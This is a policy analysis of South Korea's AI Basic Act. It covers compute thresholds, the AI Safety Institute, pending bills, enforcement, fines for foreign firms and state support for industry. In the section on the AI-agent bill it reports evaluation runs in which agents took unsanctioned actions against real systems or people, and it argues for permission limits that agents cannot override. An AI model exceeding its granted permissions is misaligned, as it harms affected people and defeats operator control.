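*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria. Computing alone doesn't easily explain this, because the research group Epoch AI had already estimated that xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10^26 operations, which would exceed the computing threshold. MSIT may have doubted such estimates, which outsiders make without access to company records, or thought that the most powerful models did not meet one of the other conditions.

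MSIT does not appear to have announced since then that any model is covered. That is unsurprising for Korean models, if Solar Open is any guide, but harder to explain for the largest foreign ones. *My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes a guess that Anthropic's Claude Mythos was plausibly among the first models large enough to make good use of 10^27 operations. The guess assumes about 1.2 trillion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter, which gives roughly 10^27 operations under the standard formula.

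This is a rough guess, because outsiders can't check either figure. But even if it is several times too high, Mythos would still be above the threshold.

At least a few models probably meet the computing condition, and a company would struggle to argue that its most powerful model doesn't use the most advanced technology. MSIT could resolve much of the uncertainty by explaining how it applies the third condition. It could also ask the biggest developers for their training compute totals, though it is generally holding off on formal investigations during the grace period.

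### Is computing power still a good test?

A fixed computing threshold can miss increasingly capable models over time, because better training methods and data let developers get more ability from the same amount of computing. If such improvements halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations to train today could be matched in two years by one that takes 5 × 10^25. The new model would be just as dangerous if misused, but its developer would have no duties under Article 32.

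The decree makes this problem worse by requiring a model to meet all three conditions. MSIT can therefore exempt a model above the 10^26 compute threshold using the other two conditions, but it can't use them to include a model below it. If any one condition were enough, the compute threshold could cover the largest models and the condition on serious effects could cover smaller but dangerous ones.

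ITIF criticizes the threshold, as it does labels, for creating paperwork without accountability. The threshold has created little paperwork so far because no model is officially covered. ITIF's doubt about accountability is more convincing, because total training compute doesn't directly measure what a model can do or how carefully its developer has tested it.

There is still a good case for keeping a threshold of this kind. Caputo (2025) explains that large training runs need huge amounts of chips and energy, so regulators can see which companies are preparing one. The size of a run also roughly predicts how capable the model will be, at least when most of the computing goes into the main training run. Governments therefore get some warning before the model exists, whereas tests of its abilities have to come later and can miss abilities that users go on to discover.

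A threshold is also easy to apply. Most Korean start-ups can tell with one multiplication that Article 32 doesn't apply to them, whereas a rule based only on dangerous abilities might require them to pay for tests to prove it. California's law also uses 10^26, so the largest American developers already need to know whether they exceed it.

Computing power probably works best as a first filter, combined with another way to cover smaller models that turn out to be dangerous. The government could lower the threshold without the Assembly, because it is in the decree. At 10^25, the figure in the EU's law, Llama 3.1 405B would meet the computing condition and Solar Open would not. But Article 32 refers to the computing power used in training, so only the Assembly could add a separate test based on what a model can do.

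### What the AI Safety Institute can contribute

The AI Safety Institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the Assembly passed the Act, and Article 12 later gave it a statutory basis. It is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a large state-funded research body. Developers submit their Article 32 results to MSIT, but the government would naturally turn to the institute for people who can judge them.

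The institute is building a national system for evaluating the safety of AI, according to 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*. 정 also visited Selectstar, a private Korean firm that designs tests for the AI services its clients use and looks for weaknesses through red-teaming. A national system could give such firms common methods and give MSIT a basis for deciding whether an AI might have a widespread and serious effect.

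Some of the institute's other work is less directly about the models. *유럽연합 인공지능법 범용인공지능모델(GPAI) 실천강령 안내서*, by 최, 송 and colleagues, translates and explains the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which should help Korean developers that want to sell in Europe. The institute also publishes a quarterly forecast. For the third, in February 2026, its staff analysed which words appeared together in three months of news reports and found that "regulation" was the most central (K-AISI, *제3차 AI 안전 예측 보고서 발간*, 2026). They then worked with experts on three scenarios, in which governments lead on AI safety, industry leads, or rivalry between countries splits the field. This is a reasonable way to follow the public debate, but MSIT can't use it to judge how dangerous a particular model is.

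The institute's head, Kim Myung-joo, wants it to be useful to ordinary people as well. In a November 2026 interview, Kim said that if the state is turning the country into an AI society, people with new worries about AI need somewhere to discuss them. Kim also warned that AI can harm people who have never used it.

A lack of money may limit what the institute can do. 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, reported figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained from MSIT. For 2027, the ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure but less than 30 billion won on AI safety and trust, a 224-fold difference. Chips and data centres cost far more than testers, so the ratio alone doesn't prove that the safety budget is too small. But testing frontier models takes scarce specialists and substantial computing power, and the budget of less than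 30 billion won has to cover the whole field of safety and trust.

The institute also depends on MSIT to act on its findings, since the ministry issues the corrective orders. Schwab and colleagues found that almost all the evaluation bodies they studied lacked the power to act on their results. Separating evaluation from enforcement can help, because developers may share more with researchers who can't punish them, but it works only if the ministry responds quickly to the researchers' warnings.

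### Kim Sung-won's bill on dangerous models

Kim Sung-won and nine other members want to let the state designate and control AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. According to 안, they argue that the Act has only general rules on high-impact AI and does too little about high-risk models and cyberattacks. That description omits Article 32, which deals with powerful models, though the government has not yet said that any model falls under it.

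Designation could extend the safety duties to models below the threshold. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations proved very good at hacking into power stations, the state could act without waiting for a larger model to cross the threshold. MSIT would need evidence of what the model can do, which would make the Safety Institute's tests much more important than they are now.

The bill's effect would depend on the criteria for designation and on what the state could do after designating a model. A developer can calculate its computing total in advance but can't easily predict how an official will judge national security. Designation might also come too late, since an order from Seoul won't remove the copies of a model that a developer has already put online for anyone to download. The bill would be more useful if the state could examine a model before release, but most frontier developers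 are foreign and could respond by launching later in Korea or not at all.

### Kim Hyun's bill on AI agents

A bill from Kim Hyun and 11 other members covers AI agents, which carry out tasks by using other software, such as email, databases or payment systems. It would require operators to set limits on an agent's permissions in advance and to manage the security risks and malfunctions that can arise when the agent connects to outside systems.

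The operator of an AI travel agent might let it read a customer's calendar and spend up to 500,000 won, but not open the customer's other files or change a password. The model's size matters little here, because a small model with access to a bank account can do more damage than a huge one that only answers questions. Article 32 would never cover the small model.

Written instructions to the agent would not be enough. Schwab and colleagues mention that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 cases in ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. An operator would therefore need technical limits that the agent can't override, such as a payment card that declines any purchase over 500,000 won. The company that connects the agent to the card is usually better placed to set this limit than the model's developer, so service operators would probably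 have to do most of the work under this bill.

The bill is mainly about prevention. According to 김, critics at the Seoul event in November said that the Act also lacks adequate procedures for assigning responsibility when an AI acting on its own causes an accident, and for compensating the victims. Limits on permissions would help a little, because a record of what the operator allowed would show whether the agent had exceeded its authority. But if the travel agent bought the wrong ticket for 400,000 won, it would have stayed within its limits, and the customer, the operator and the model's developer would still have to argue about who should pay.

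## How is the law enforced, and what must foreign companies do?

MSIT enforces the AI Basic Act by investigating suspected violations, ordering companies to stop or correct them, and imposing administrative fines of up to 30 million won (about $20,000). It has refrained from using most of these powers since the Act took effect, but could start using them fully on 22 January 2027.

### From a complaint to an order

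Under Article 40, MSIT can open an investigation if it discovers or suspects a violation, or if someone, such as a customer or a rival company, reports one. *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, lists three areas MSIT may investigate: notices and labels for generative AI, the safety duties for very large models, and the duties for high-impact AI.

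MSIT can demand documents and send officials to a company's premises to examine its records. Korea's general statute on administrative investigations normally requires seven days' written notice of a visit, unless the company might destroy evidence.

Before the Act took effect, companies worried that anyone could trigger an investigation by filing a complaint. Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reported fears that a single investigation could cripple a start-up. MSIT responded by adding exceptions to the draft decree. According to ITIF, the draft let the ministry skip an investigation if a complaint was frivolous or meant to obstruct officials, or if the ministry already had enough evidence, in which case it could still issue an order against the company.

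ITIF also wants the decree to limit what MSIT can ask for. Officials checking a hiring tool would need the company's risk management plan, for example, but not its sales forecasts. That seems reasonable, as long as MSIT can still request technical records, since a plan doesn't prove that anyone followed it.

If MSIT finds a violation, it can order the company to stop or correct it. For example, if an app lets users download realistic pictures without labels, MSIT could order the company to add labels and block downloads until it has. The order concerns the violation, so it would not normally shut down the whole app. The company could challenge the order in court, but filing a lawsuit does not automatically suspend it.

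Article 40 gives MSIT some legal authority to stop AI systems, and such authority matters in practice. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm, classified by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80 percent of them. Where the harm was informational, economic or societal, the usual obstacle was a lack of legal or institutional authority.

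For AI agents, the obstacle was more often technical. An employer can withdraw a hiring tool in an afternoon, but switching off an agent that is moving money between accounts may leave payments half finished. Perez also surveyed 40 AI laws and similar documents, including Korean ones, and found that none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when the system may start again. An order under Article 40 would have to settle these details case by case.

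### Which failures lead straight to a fine

Article 43 allows an administrative fine for only three failures: not giving advance notice, not appointing a required domestic representative, and not obeying an order from MSIT. An operator that breaches any other binding duty can be fined only if it then disobeys an order about that duty.

| Failure | First sanction | When a fine is possible |
|---|---|---|
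| No advance notice of high-impact or generative AI (Article 31) | Fine | Immediately |
| No domestic representative, if the company needs one (Article 36) | Fine | Immediately |
| No label on AI-generated output, including deepfakes (Article 31) | Order | If the company disobeys |
| Breach of the safety duties for very large models (Article 32) | Order | If the company disobeys |
| Breach of the duties for high-impact AI (Article 34) | Order | If the company disobeys |
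| No impact assessment (Article 35) | None, because companies only have to make an effort | – |

It is a little odd that a shop that forgets to disclose that its chatbot uses AI can be fined at once, while a company that releases thousands of unmarked deepfakes first gets a chance to correct the problem. This may be because officials can easily check whether a notice exists, but need more judgment to decide whether a picture looks real or a risk plan is good enough.

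It is less clear what happens to a company that never checks whether its AI is high-impact. Shin & Kim list a corrective order as the sanction for the high-impact duties as a group, including this check under Article 33. But the Future of Privacy Forum's list of what MSIT may investigate covers only the duties that apply to high-impact AI. If that list is complete, a company that skipped the check would face enforcement only if its AI turned out to be high-impact and it had also neglected those duties.

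Refusing to cooperate with an investigation is not one of the three grounds for a fine either. MSIT could still act against a missing label, because anyone can download a picture and check for one. It would be much harder for MSIT to prove that a company had no plan for human oversight if the company withheld its files.

Under Korea's general statute on administrative fines, the authority must let a company give its side before fining it. If the company objects within 60 days of receiving the fine, the fine loses its effect and a court decides the matter afresh.

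### The criminal penalty for leaking secrets

Article 42 separately makes it a crime to leak confidential information learned through work under the Act. The penalty is up to three years in prison or a criminal fine of up to 30 million won, according to ITIF. Administrative fines under the Act have the same maximum, but they are not criminal punishments and do not result in a criminal record.

The confidentiality duty is in Article 7, which sets up the presidential strategy council. A typical breach would be a council member telling a competitor about a start-up's unreleased product. Under Article 41, council members and people who carry out tasks for the government count as public officials for the purpose of penalties, which matters for offences such as bribery.

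ITIF asks MSIT to match the penalties under Article 42 to the severity of the violation, so that they don't discourage companies from cooperating. This request seems misplaced, because leaving out a label or a risk plan isn't an offence under that article. A decree also couldn't change a criminal penalty that the Assembly set in the Act.

### What MSIT has suspended, and until when

MSIT's grace period of at least a year covers investigations and corrective orders as well as fines, according to Shin & Kim. Digital Today reported that the government wanted to soften the Act's impact amid concerns that it could hold back the Korean AI industry's growth.

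MSIT will still investigate in exceptional cases. Shin & Kim describe these as serious social problems, such as deaths or human rights violations, and Digital Today adds damage to the nation. They would clearly include a death linked to a faulty medical AI, but not a missing notice on a shopping chatbot. If a hiring tool rejected hundreds of women because of their sex, that might qualify as a human rights violation, but probably only after someone noticed the pattern. Until then, MSIT would have little reason to check whether the tool's operator had any of the safeguards that Article 34 requires.

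The grace period comes from MSIT's own decision, not from the Act, so the ministry could end or extend it without a vote in the Assembly. That decision does not bind courts or other regulators.

The general statute on fines also gives authorities five years from the end of a violation to impose a fine, so MSIT could in theory fine a company in 2027 for giving no notice in 2026. The company would have a strong defence if it had fixed the problem by then, since the ministry had publicly told businesses that it would hold off on fines, but a much weaker one if it was still giving no notice when the grace period ended.

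The period may run past 22 January 2027, because MSIT promised "at least" a year. As of early December 2026, MSIT does not appear to have announced an extension or a final date. It also does not seem to have announced any investigation, order or fine under the Act. That would fit its promise to act only in exceptional cases, although it could have opened an investigation without announcing it.

Korean ministries have extended grace periods on fines before, sometimes by years. When tenants and landlords had to start reporting home leases in June 2021, the land ministry promised a year without fines. It then extended the grace period three times, until the end of May 2025.

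There is also a practical reason to extend the grace period. If it ended before MSIT had finished its new guidelines on high-impact AI, companies could face orders based on guidelines the ministry was about to replace. Many companies are also still unsure about the basics. 조 reported in September that MSIT's help desk had received 461 online questions, 212 of them about the transparency duties.

But some duties are clearer than others. Most companies can work out how to tell users that a chatbot runs on AI, and doing so costs little. MSIT could start enforcing advance notice in January and delay enforcing the high-impact duties until companies have had a few months to study the new guidelines.

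### Which foreign companies need a representative

Article 36 requires some foreign operators to appoint a domestic representative and report the appointment to MSIT. It applies to operators with no address or place of business in Korea. Under Article 29 of the decree, such an operator needs a representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million at the International Trade Administration's exchange rate).
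- Its revenue from AI services in the previous year was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It had an average of at least 1 million daily users in Korea over the last three months of the previous year.
- MSIT has fined it for disobeying a stop or corrective order.

*A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act*, a Mondaq article on the draft decree, says the conditions on total revenue and users resemble those in Korea's privacy law, while the one on AI revenue is new. Because of the new condition, a company that earns all its money from AI can need a representative even if its revenue is a hundredth of what the total revenue condition requires.

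The user condition can take a long time to apply because it is based on user numbers from the end of the previous year. If a small foreign company launched an app in January 2027 and had 5 million daily Korean users by March, the condition would not apply to it until 2028. The condition on past fines takes even longer. It covers a small company only after MSIT has investigated it, given it an order and fined it for disobeying, and MSIT would have to do all of this without a representative to contact.

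Asia Business Daily's *OpenAI and Google Must Appoint Local Representatives* reported that MSIT named those two companies at a September 2025 briefing as subject to the requirement. Google has long had a subsidiary in Seoul, so the ministry apparently doesn't count a subsidiary's office as the parent company's own place of business.

No foreign company seems to have announced that it has appointed a representative under the Act, and MSIT does not appear to have published a list. Some may have appointed one without announcing it, since the Act requires them to tell only the ministry.

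### What the representative does

According to Shin & Kim, the representative's tasks are to submit the results of the safety work on very large models, ask MSIT to confirm whether an AI system is high-impact, and help the company meet its duties for high-impact AI.

The representative may have very little to do for an ordinary chatbot company. MSIT has not publicly identified any model that falls under the safety duties, and a general chatbot is usually not high-impact. Such a company's main duties are notices and labels, which are not among the representative's tasks. If a label were missing, MSIT would probably still contact the representative first.

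The representative can be another company or a law firm, MSIT said at the September briefing. If the representative breaks the rules while carrying out its tasks, the law treats the violation as the foreign company's own, according to *South Korea Trends and Developments* (Ko, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A foreign company is therefore responsible if its law firm fails to submit a safety report.

Such a duty can become a formality. Under Korea's privacy law, foreign companies used to appoint unrelated third parties as their representatives, which one lawmaker called "formal" compliance, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The Assembly amended that law in 2025, and foreign companies with a Korean business unit must now appoint that unit, while their headquarters must supervise the representative. The AI Basic Act does not appear to contain the same rule, so a company with hundreds of employees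 in Seoul might still appoint an outside law firm that knows little about its products.

### A chatbot company checks the thresholds

Suppose a company in Toronto offers a chatbot worldwide and has no office in Korea. Last year it earned 400 billion won (about $265 million), all from the chatbot, including 6 billion won from Korean subscribers. From October to December, an average of 300,000 people in Korea used the chatbot each day.

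| Condition | Threshold | The company | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | 1 trillion won | 400 billion won | No |
| AI service revenue | 10 billion won | 400 billion won worldwide, 6 billion won in Korea | Yes, if worldwide revenue counts |
| Average daily users in Korea | 1 million | 300,000 | No |
| Fine for disobeying an order | One | None | No |

Whether the company must appoint a representative depends on whether the threshold applies to worldwide or Korean AI revenue. The company's worldwide AI revenue is 40 times the threshold, but its Korean AI revenue is below it. The summaries by Shin & Kim and the International Trade Administration mention Korea only in the condition on users, which suggests that worldwide revenue counts. The company should therefore appoint a representative, or at least ask MSIT's help desk before deciding not to.

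If the company needs a representative and doesn't appoint one, it can be fined up to 30 million won, or 0.0075 percent of its annual revenue. If it also failed to tell users that they were talking to AI, the two fines together could reach 60 million won.

The fine of 30 million won is more noticeable when compared with the company's annual revenue in Korea. It is 0.5 percent of that revenue, or a little less than two days' worth.

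### Do the thresholds follow the risk?

ITIF wants the Assembly to remove the revenue and user thresholds. It argues that a company's size does not show how dangerous its AI is, and that stricter rules for foreign companies leave gaps in the oversight of domestic companies. Under its proposal, only high-impact AI would trigger the extra oversight, wherever the provider is based.

The point about size is a good one, because a company's users and revenue can be a poor guide to the harm its product could do. A foreign start-up that earned 3 billion won a year selling X-ray-reading software to ten Korean hospitals would need no representative, although a mistake could kill a patient. The maker of a popular selfie-filter app would need one as soon as it had enough users or revenue.

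ITIF's complaint about unequal treatment is less convincing. A Korean company already has an address where MSIT can deliver an order and inspect records, so making it appoint a representative would achieve nothing. Article 36 gives MSIT a similar point of contact for companies abroad. Domestic and foreign companies have the same duties on labels, safety and high-impact AI.

Using high-impact status as the only trigger would also create a loophole, because companies judge that status themselves. A foreign company could avoid appointing a representative by deciding that its AI was not high-impact, and MSIT would have nobody in Korea to ask about that decision. It would be better to keep the present thresholds and add high-impact AI as another trigger. That would cover the X-ray company without exempting large chatbot providers.

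### Is 30 million won enough to deter anyone?

The fine affects the companies with the most users least. The maximum is 0.003 percent of annual revenue for a company with 1 trillion won in revenue, and 0.3 percent for one with 10 billion won. Fines under the EU's law can reach 7 percent of global annual turnover, as Choi notes. If a large company believed that labels put customers off, it could omit them and pay the Korean fine with little effect on its finances.

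A common reply is that companies fear orders and bad publicity more than fines. The Toronto company earns about 16 million won a day in Korea, so a week-long order to stop serving Korean customers would cost it nearly four times the maximum fine. Korea's privacy regulator used a similar measure in February 2025, when it announced a temporary halt to new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, though it acted under the privacy law rather than the AI Basic Act.

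A government order can also affect more people than it targets. Perez describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until it had satisfied the government. A Korean order would be easier to confine to one country, because companies can usually tell roughly where a user is. But a company that runs one version of its product worldwide might find it cheaper to change the product everywhere.

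This reply is weak because the penalty for disobeying an order is also a fine of up to 30 million won. A Korean company that hopes for public contracts or government support will almost certainly obey. A foreign company with no staff or assets in Korea has less to lose, and MSIT may struggle to collect the fine. Having a representative doesn't solve this, because the foreign company, not the representative, owes the fine.

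The threat of reputational damage also affects some companies more than others. A Korean bank is unlikely to buy software from a supplier that MSIT has just ordered to correct its risk management, but someone who uses a free picture app probably won't care about such an order or even hear of it. The start-ups' fear of investigations suggests the threat is real for small domestic companies, although they had an interest in stressing that fear while asking for exceptions. There is less reason to think the threat would worry a large foreign company.

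ITIF proposes higher penalties for systemic or repeated violations and lower ones for minor or first offences. MSIT can vary fines by decree only up to the Act's limit of 30 million won, so higher fines would need an amendment. Raising the fixed maximum would have little effect on large companies. Even a fine of 300 million won, ten times the present limit, would equal less than seven hours of the Toronto company's revenue. To deter companies of that size, the Assembly would have to link the maximum to revenue, as the EU does.

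## What does the law do for the AI industry?

Chapter III, the longest in the AI Basic Act, sets out how the state is to help the AI industry. The Act as a whole combines Europe's emphasis on basic rights with America's promotion of industry, and slightly favours industry, according to 양 (2025), *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계*, an article on AI and social security.

The articles on promotion are much harder to enforce than the ones that regulate companies. MSIT can fine a company that doesn't tell users its product uses AI, but a company has no similar remedy if the government never opens a test facility.

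### What the state must do and what it may do

Some articles in Chapter III require the government to act, while others only allow it to. The table combines ITIF's account of the original articles with Shin & Kim's summary of the provisions that took effect in July 2026.

| Article | The state must | The state may |
|---|---|---|
| 13 Research | – | Fund projects on technology trends, commercialisation, safety, privacy and effects on society |
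| 14 Standards | Strengthen cooperation with international standards bodies | Write and spread standards; support private work on them |
| 15 Training data | Make policies on producing and using data; run a central data platform | Fund datasets; charge fees in some cases |
| 16 Adoption of AI | Consider AI products first when public bodies buy | Help businesses and public bodies with advice, training and costs |
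| 17 Small firms | Give small and medium-sized firms priority in AI support | – |
| 17-2 Cost of using AI | – | Pay some or all of the cost for people who have difficulty using AI |
| 18 Start-ups | – | Support training, commercialisation and financing; use the state's venture fund |
| 19 AI in other industries | Make policies to encourage it | Favour such projects in state research funding |
| 20 Existing rules | Improve them to help the industry develop | Support research and public consultation on reforms |
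| 21 Skilled staff | Train specialists in Korea | Attract specialists from abroad |
| 22 International work | Follow global trends and promote cooperation | Help firms expand abroad |
| 22-2 Research institutes | – | Allow universities, companies and others to set them up; support them |
| 23 Clusters | – | Designate areas for AI firms and support the firms there |
| 24 Test facilities | – | Set up places to test and certify new technology |
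| 25 Data centres | Promote their construction and use, including by small firms and in the regions | – |
| 26 Industry association | – | Subsidise its work |

Many of the obligations only require the government to have a policy. Article 21, for example, makes MSIT responsible for training AI specialists but sets no number or deadline, so the ministry could run a few small courses and say it had complied.

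Article 15 is more specific because it provides for a data platform, and anyone can check whether that platform exists. The platform has to let users find training data in one place, and companies can generally use it for free. The draft decree let the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) charge for some data but exempted public, non-profit and educational users.

The Act also directs the state to support exemptions from other laws for some AI products. These are products that come from state-funded research, according to a September 2026 column by the patent attorney Kwon Eun-gu on the news site iNews24. A company can seek a temporary permit, or an exemption that suspends particular rules during a trial. In May 2026, for instance, MSIT approved a trial of an AI system for severely injured patients. Hospitals may record video in trauma rooms without prior consent, because many patients arrive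 unconscious, but they must seek consent afterwards and remove identifying details.

Kwon warns that an exemption covers only the rules it names. The company keeps its duties under the AI Basic Act and still has to compensate anyone it harms. Kwon also points out that the patients never applied to take part, so a trial should test safeguards such as limits on access to the video as carefully as it tests the technology.

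### The master plan and its deadlines

Article 6 requires MSIT to draw up an AI master plan every three years. The presidential strategy council and MSIT published the 2026–2028 plan in February 2026 as the Korea AI Action Plan. It contains 99 tasks and 326 recommendations, and each recommendation has a deadline and a ministry in charge. MSIT is responsible for 121 recommendations, the education ministry for 32 and the industry ministry for 31.

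The plan gives ministries until the end of March 2026 for 81 recommendations and until the end of the year for another 185. About 82 percent of the deadlines fall in the first year of the three-year plan. Many of these are for writing further plans. For example, MSIT had until June to complete a general plan for building data centres, and it could meet that deadline before any new ones were built.

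The government does not appear to have published a count of the deadlines it has met. At least one recommendation has led to a change in the law. The plan called for a bill by June requiring state projects to share their training data on AI Hub, and the Assembly had passed that amendment by October. In November the strategy council set up seven task forces to speed up its main AI projects, according to *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설* (박, 2026).

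Park writes that MSIT softened the Act's duties through its decree and guidelines partly because of the goal of becoming a leading AI power. Item 34 of the plan now calls for the National Assembly to amend the Act itself.

### What would count as third place?

The government wants South Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers, a goal officials shorten to "AI G3". This is one of the 123 national tasks that President Lee's government set in September 2025. *AI 관련 정부지원사업 동향* (김돈정, 2026) summarises these tasks in an overview of state AI programmes.

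The master plan's summary repeats the goal but gives no index for measuring it. Some of the plan's narrower goals are easier to check, such as raising Korea's share of the world market for system semiconductors, the chips that process data rather than store it, from about 3 percent to at least 10 percent by 2030. But the goal of ranking first in "physical AI" by 2030 is as hard to measure as third place overall.

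South Korea's position varies between published AI rankings. Tortoise Media's Global AI Index ranked the country sixth in 2024, with Singapore third. Stanford University's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, using data for the same year, ranked South Korea fourth, with India third. South Korea's score in the Stanford ranking was less than half of China's, so even a country in third place could still be far behind the top two.

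Neither ranking describes 2026, but the plan assesses the country's position that February. It calls the American and Chinese lead in technology overwhelming and says Korea is still weak in physical AI, despite its strengths in manufacturing and robot hardware. South Korea is probably a serious contender for third place, but the government could claim success or be accused of failure depending on the index used.

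### Where the money comes from

The Act contains no budget. Article 37 covers funding for the industry in general terms, and the Assembly decides each year how much to spend. ITIF puts the government's AI budget for 2026 at 10.1 trillion won (about $6.7 billion), up from 3.3 trillion won in 2025. The 2026 figure is the government's proposal, because ITIF wrote before the Assembly had voted on that year's budget. For 2027, MSIT alone plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure.

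The Act is not responsible for all this spending. The government could have bought chips and funded research without the Act, and some of the largest programmes started before it took effect.

MSIT is funding Korean companies to develop sovereign foundation models, which are general-purpose models that the country can use without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. It chose five teams in August 2025, and they presented their first models on 30 December (photograph in 아주경제, *AI Basic Act takes effect*). MSIT dropped two of the teams in January 2026.

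One early result is a legal assistant for civil servants, which the government began testing on 14 July 2026. Shin & Kim report that officials built it in about a month and that it uses the sovereign model, among others, to answer questions about statutes and court decisions. All central and local government employees can try it, but they may use its answers only as working material, not as a final legal judgment. The government has therefore found a use for the model, but this gives little indication of whether a private company would choose it over a foreign one.

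**State purchases of GPUs.** GPUs are the chips mainly used to train AI. The government had planned to acquire at least 50,000 by 2030, but the master plan says that is too few for a top-three country and moves the deadline to the end of 2028. MSIT has until the end of 2026 to decide how to divide the chips among users. Companies are buying many more. Nvidia announced in October 2025 that it would supply more than 260,000 GPUs to the Korean government and large Korean firms combined.

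If each of the 50,000 chips performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, together they could reach Article 32's computing threshold in about 58 days. In practice the government will divide the chips among many projects, but if the push for a leading Korean model succeeds, that model could eventually fall under the safety duties.

The government launched the national growth fund in December 2025 to channel 150 trillion won over five years into AI, chips and other strategic industries. The fund's legal basis is the Korea Development Bank Act, not the AI Basic Act.

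**Data centres.** Article 25 gives the government a general duty to promote data centres, but it doesn't change the rules on the electricity, land, permits and local consent that builders need. Lawmakers therefore filed a separate bill on 8 January 2026, and a subcommittee took it up on 24 February, according to 경기도의회 (2026), a bulletin from the Gyeonggi provincial council. The Assembly has since passed a special law to speed up construction, according to MLex's *South Korea passes special law to speed AI data-center expansion*.

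The master plan is also meant to draw data centres away from Seoul by applying the power-grid impact assessment differently by region. It distinguishes very large centres, which need sites with plenty of power, from small ones that could serve hospitals and manufacturers in the provinces.

The Act itself helps most clearly where it gives a ministry the legal authority it needs for a new kind of support. Article 22-3, on research institutions for securing AI technology, may be an example. The master plan calls for MSIT to open a national institute for superintelligence research by the end of 2026, and the article would be a natural legal basis for it.

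### Public bodies as first customers

Since 21 July 2026, Article 16 has required public bodies to consider AI products and services first when they buy goods or commission work. Edaily describes this as a priority review, which suggests that public bodies don't have to choose AI. A city office that needs a system for sorting complaints would look at AI products first, but it could presumably still buy ordinary software if that worked better or cost less.

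Officials need to know which products count as AI, so the amended decree created a scheme for confirming them. Under it, the minister of science and ICT checks whether a product uses AI, according to 뉴스토마토's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026). The May draft had given this job to the industry association under Article 26. The ministry may have taken the job over, or it may be responsible for the scheme while the association does the checking. Guides written in the spring may therefore be out of date on where suppliers apply.

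Confirmed products have had several advantages since August:

- Suppliers can more easily join framework contracts, in which the state signs up several suppliers and public bodies choose among them.
- They get extra points when the state checks whether a bidder is qualified for a contract with a fixed total price.
- They don't need a record of past deliveries for software contracts with a fixed unit price.
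- They can use the confirmation as technical evidence when they apply for official status as an innovative product.

Dropping the requirement for past deliveries probably helps start-ups most. A new company that makes software for sorting complaints has no sales record until a first customer buys without seeing one. The government hopes public bodies will be that customer and private buyers will follow.

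However, confirmation shows only that a product uses AI, not that the AI improves the product or that the product is safe. A supplier could add a minor AI feature to an ordinary program to get the extra points, so the scheme's value will depend on how strictly the checkers define "using AI". The procurement agency has a related problem with shell companies that bid for public contracts. In July its head promised tighter limits on them, along with more support for AI and robots, according to Edaily's *AI·로봇 등 신산업, 공공조달이 선도한다* (2026).

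Officials may also avoid AI because they fear blame if it fails. Werner (2026), in *South Korea's Revised AI Basic Act to Take Effect January 22*, writes that the amendment gives civil servants limited protection from liability when they use AI tools in good faith. Such a rule would fit with the priority for AI products, but Werner's article, on an AI auditing company's blog, is unreliable on details. Werner writes, for example, that the strategy council inspects companies, when that is MSIT's job.

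Even a willing official may find that the standard contract doesn't suit AI. 남 (2026), in *[현장] 공공 AX 확산, 관건은 '제도'…AI 특성 맞는 발주·계약 체계 갖춰야*, reported that the main issue at a National Assembly debate on 10 August was how to change the way public bodies order and contract for AI. A conventional software contract lists the features in advance and focuses on delivery. The complaint-sorting system might need new data and repeated testing for as long as the city uses it, and someone has to pay for that work.

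### Help with costs, research institutes and venture capital

Article 17-2 lets the state and local governments pay some or all of the cost of AI products and services for certain people, including those with disabilities, those aged 65 or over and those on low incomes. 뉴스토마토 reported that the July rules added job seekers and women returning from career breaks. A city could, for example, pay for a job seeker's subscription to an AI service that helps with applications.

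The article permits such payments but doesn't require them. Two job seekers with the same income could therefore get different help if only one lives in a city that runs a programme.

Eligible people also include students and graduates of universities outside the capital region, and people trained in science and engineering. Many engineers earn good salaries, so including them looks more like industrial policy than help for disadvantaged people. The government may reasonably want engineers to use the best tools, but they could compete for the same money as people who can't afford any tools.

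The amendment also created a procedure for setting up AI research institutes. Universities, companies, state-funded research bodies and non-profit organisations can apply alone or together. Applicants need enough researchers and money, a system for protecting information, and internal rules. A specialist body reviews the application, and MSIT decides whether to approve it. An approved institute can receive research funds, infrastructure and administrative help.

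The revised decree sets out how ministries can support AI start-ups through the Korea Fund of Funds, a state fund that invests in private venture funds rather than directly in companies. MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) lists this support among the decree's main contents. After consulting the ministry for small firms and start-ups, a ministry can ask Korea Venture Investment, which manages the fund, to draw up an AI investment plan. This doesn't guarantee any particular start-up an investment.

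### The bill on training data

Lee Hoon-ki and nine other members want the Act to state that developers may use training data that isn't personal information. According to 안, the sponsors see a legal gap because the privacy statute doesn't directly govern such data. For example, factory sensor readings may reveal nothing about any person, but a company may still hesitate to train a model on them if no law says it can.

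Data that contains no personal information can still belong to someone. A novel is not personal data about its readers, but its author holds the copyright. The sensor readings might be a manufacturer's trade secret. A general permission would need to state clearly that other laws still apply, or companies and courts would have to work out which rule takes precedence.

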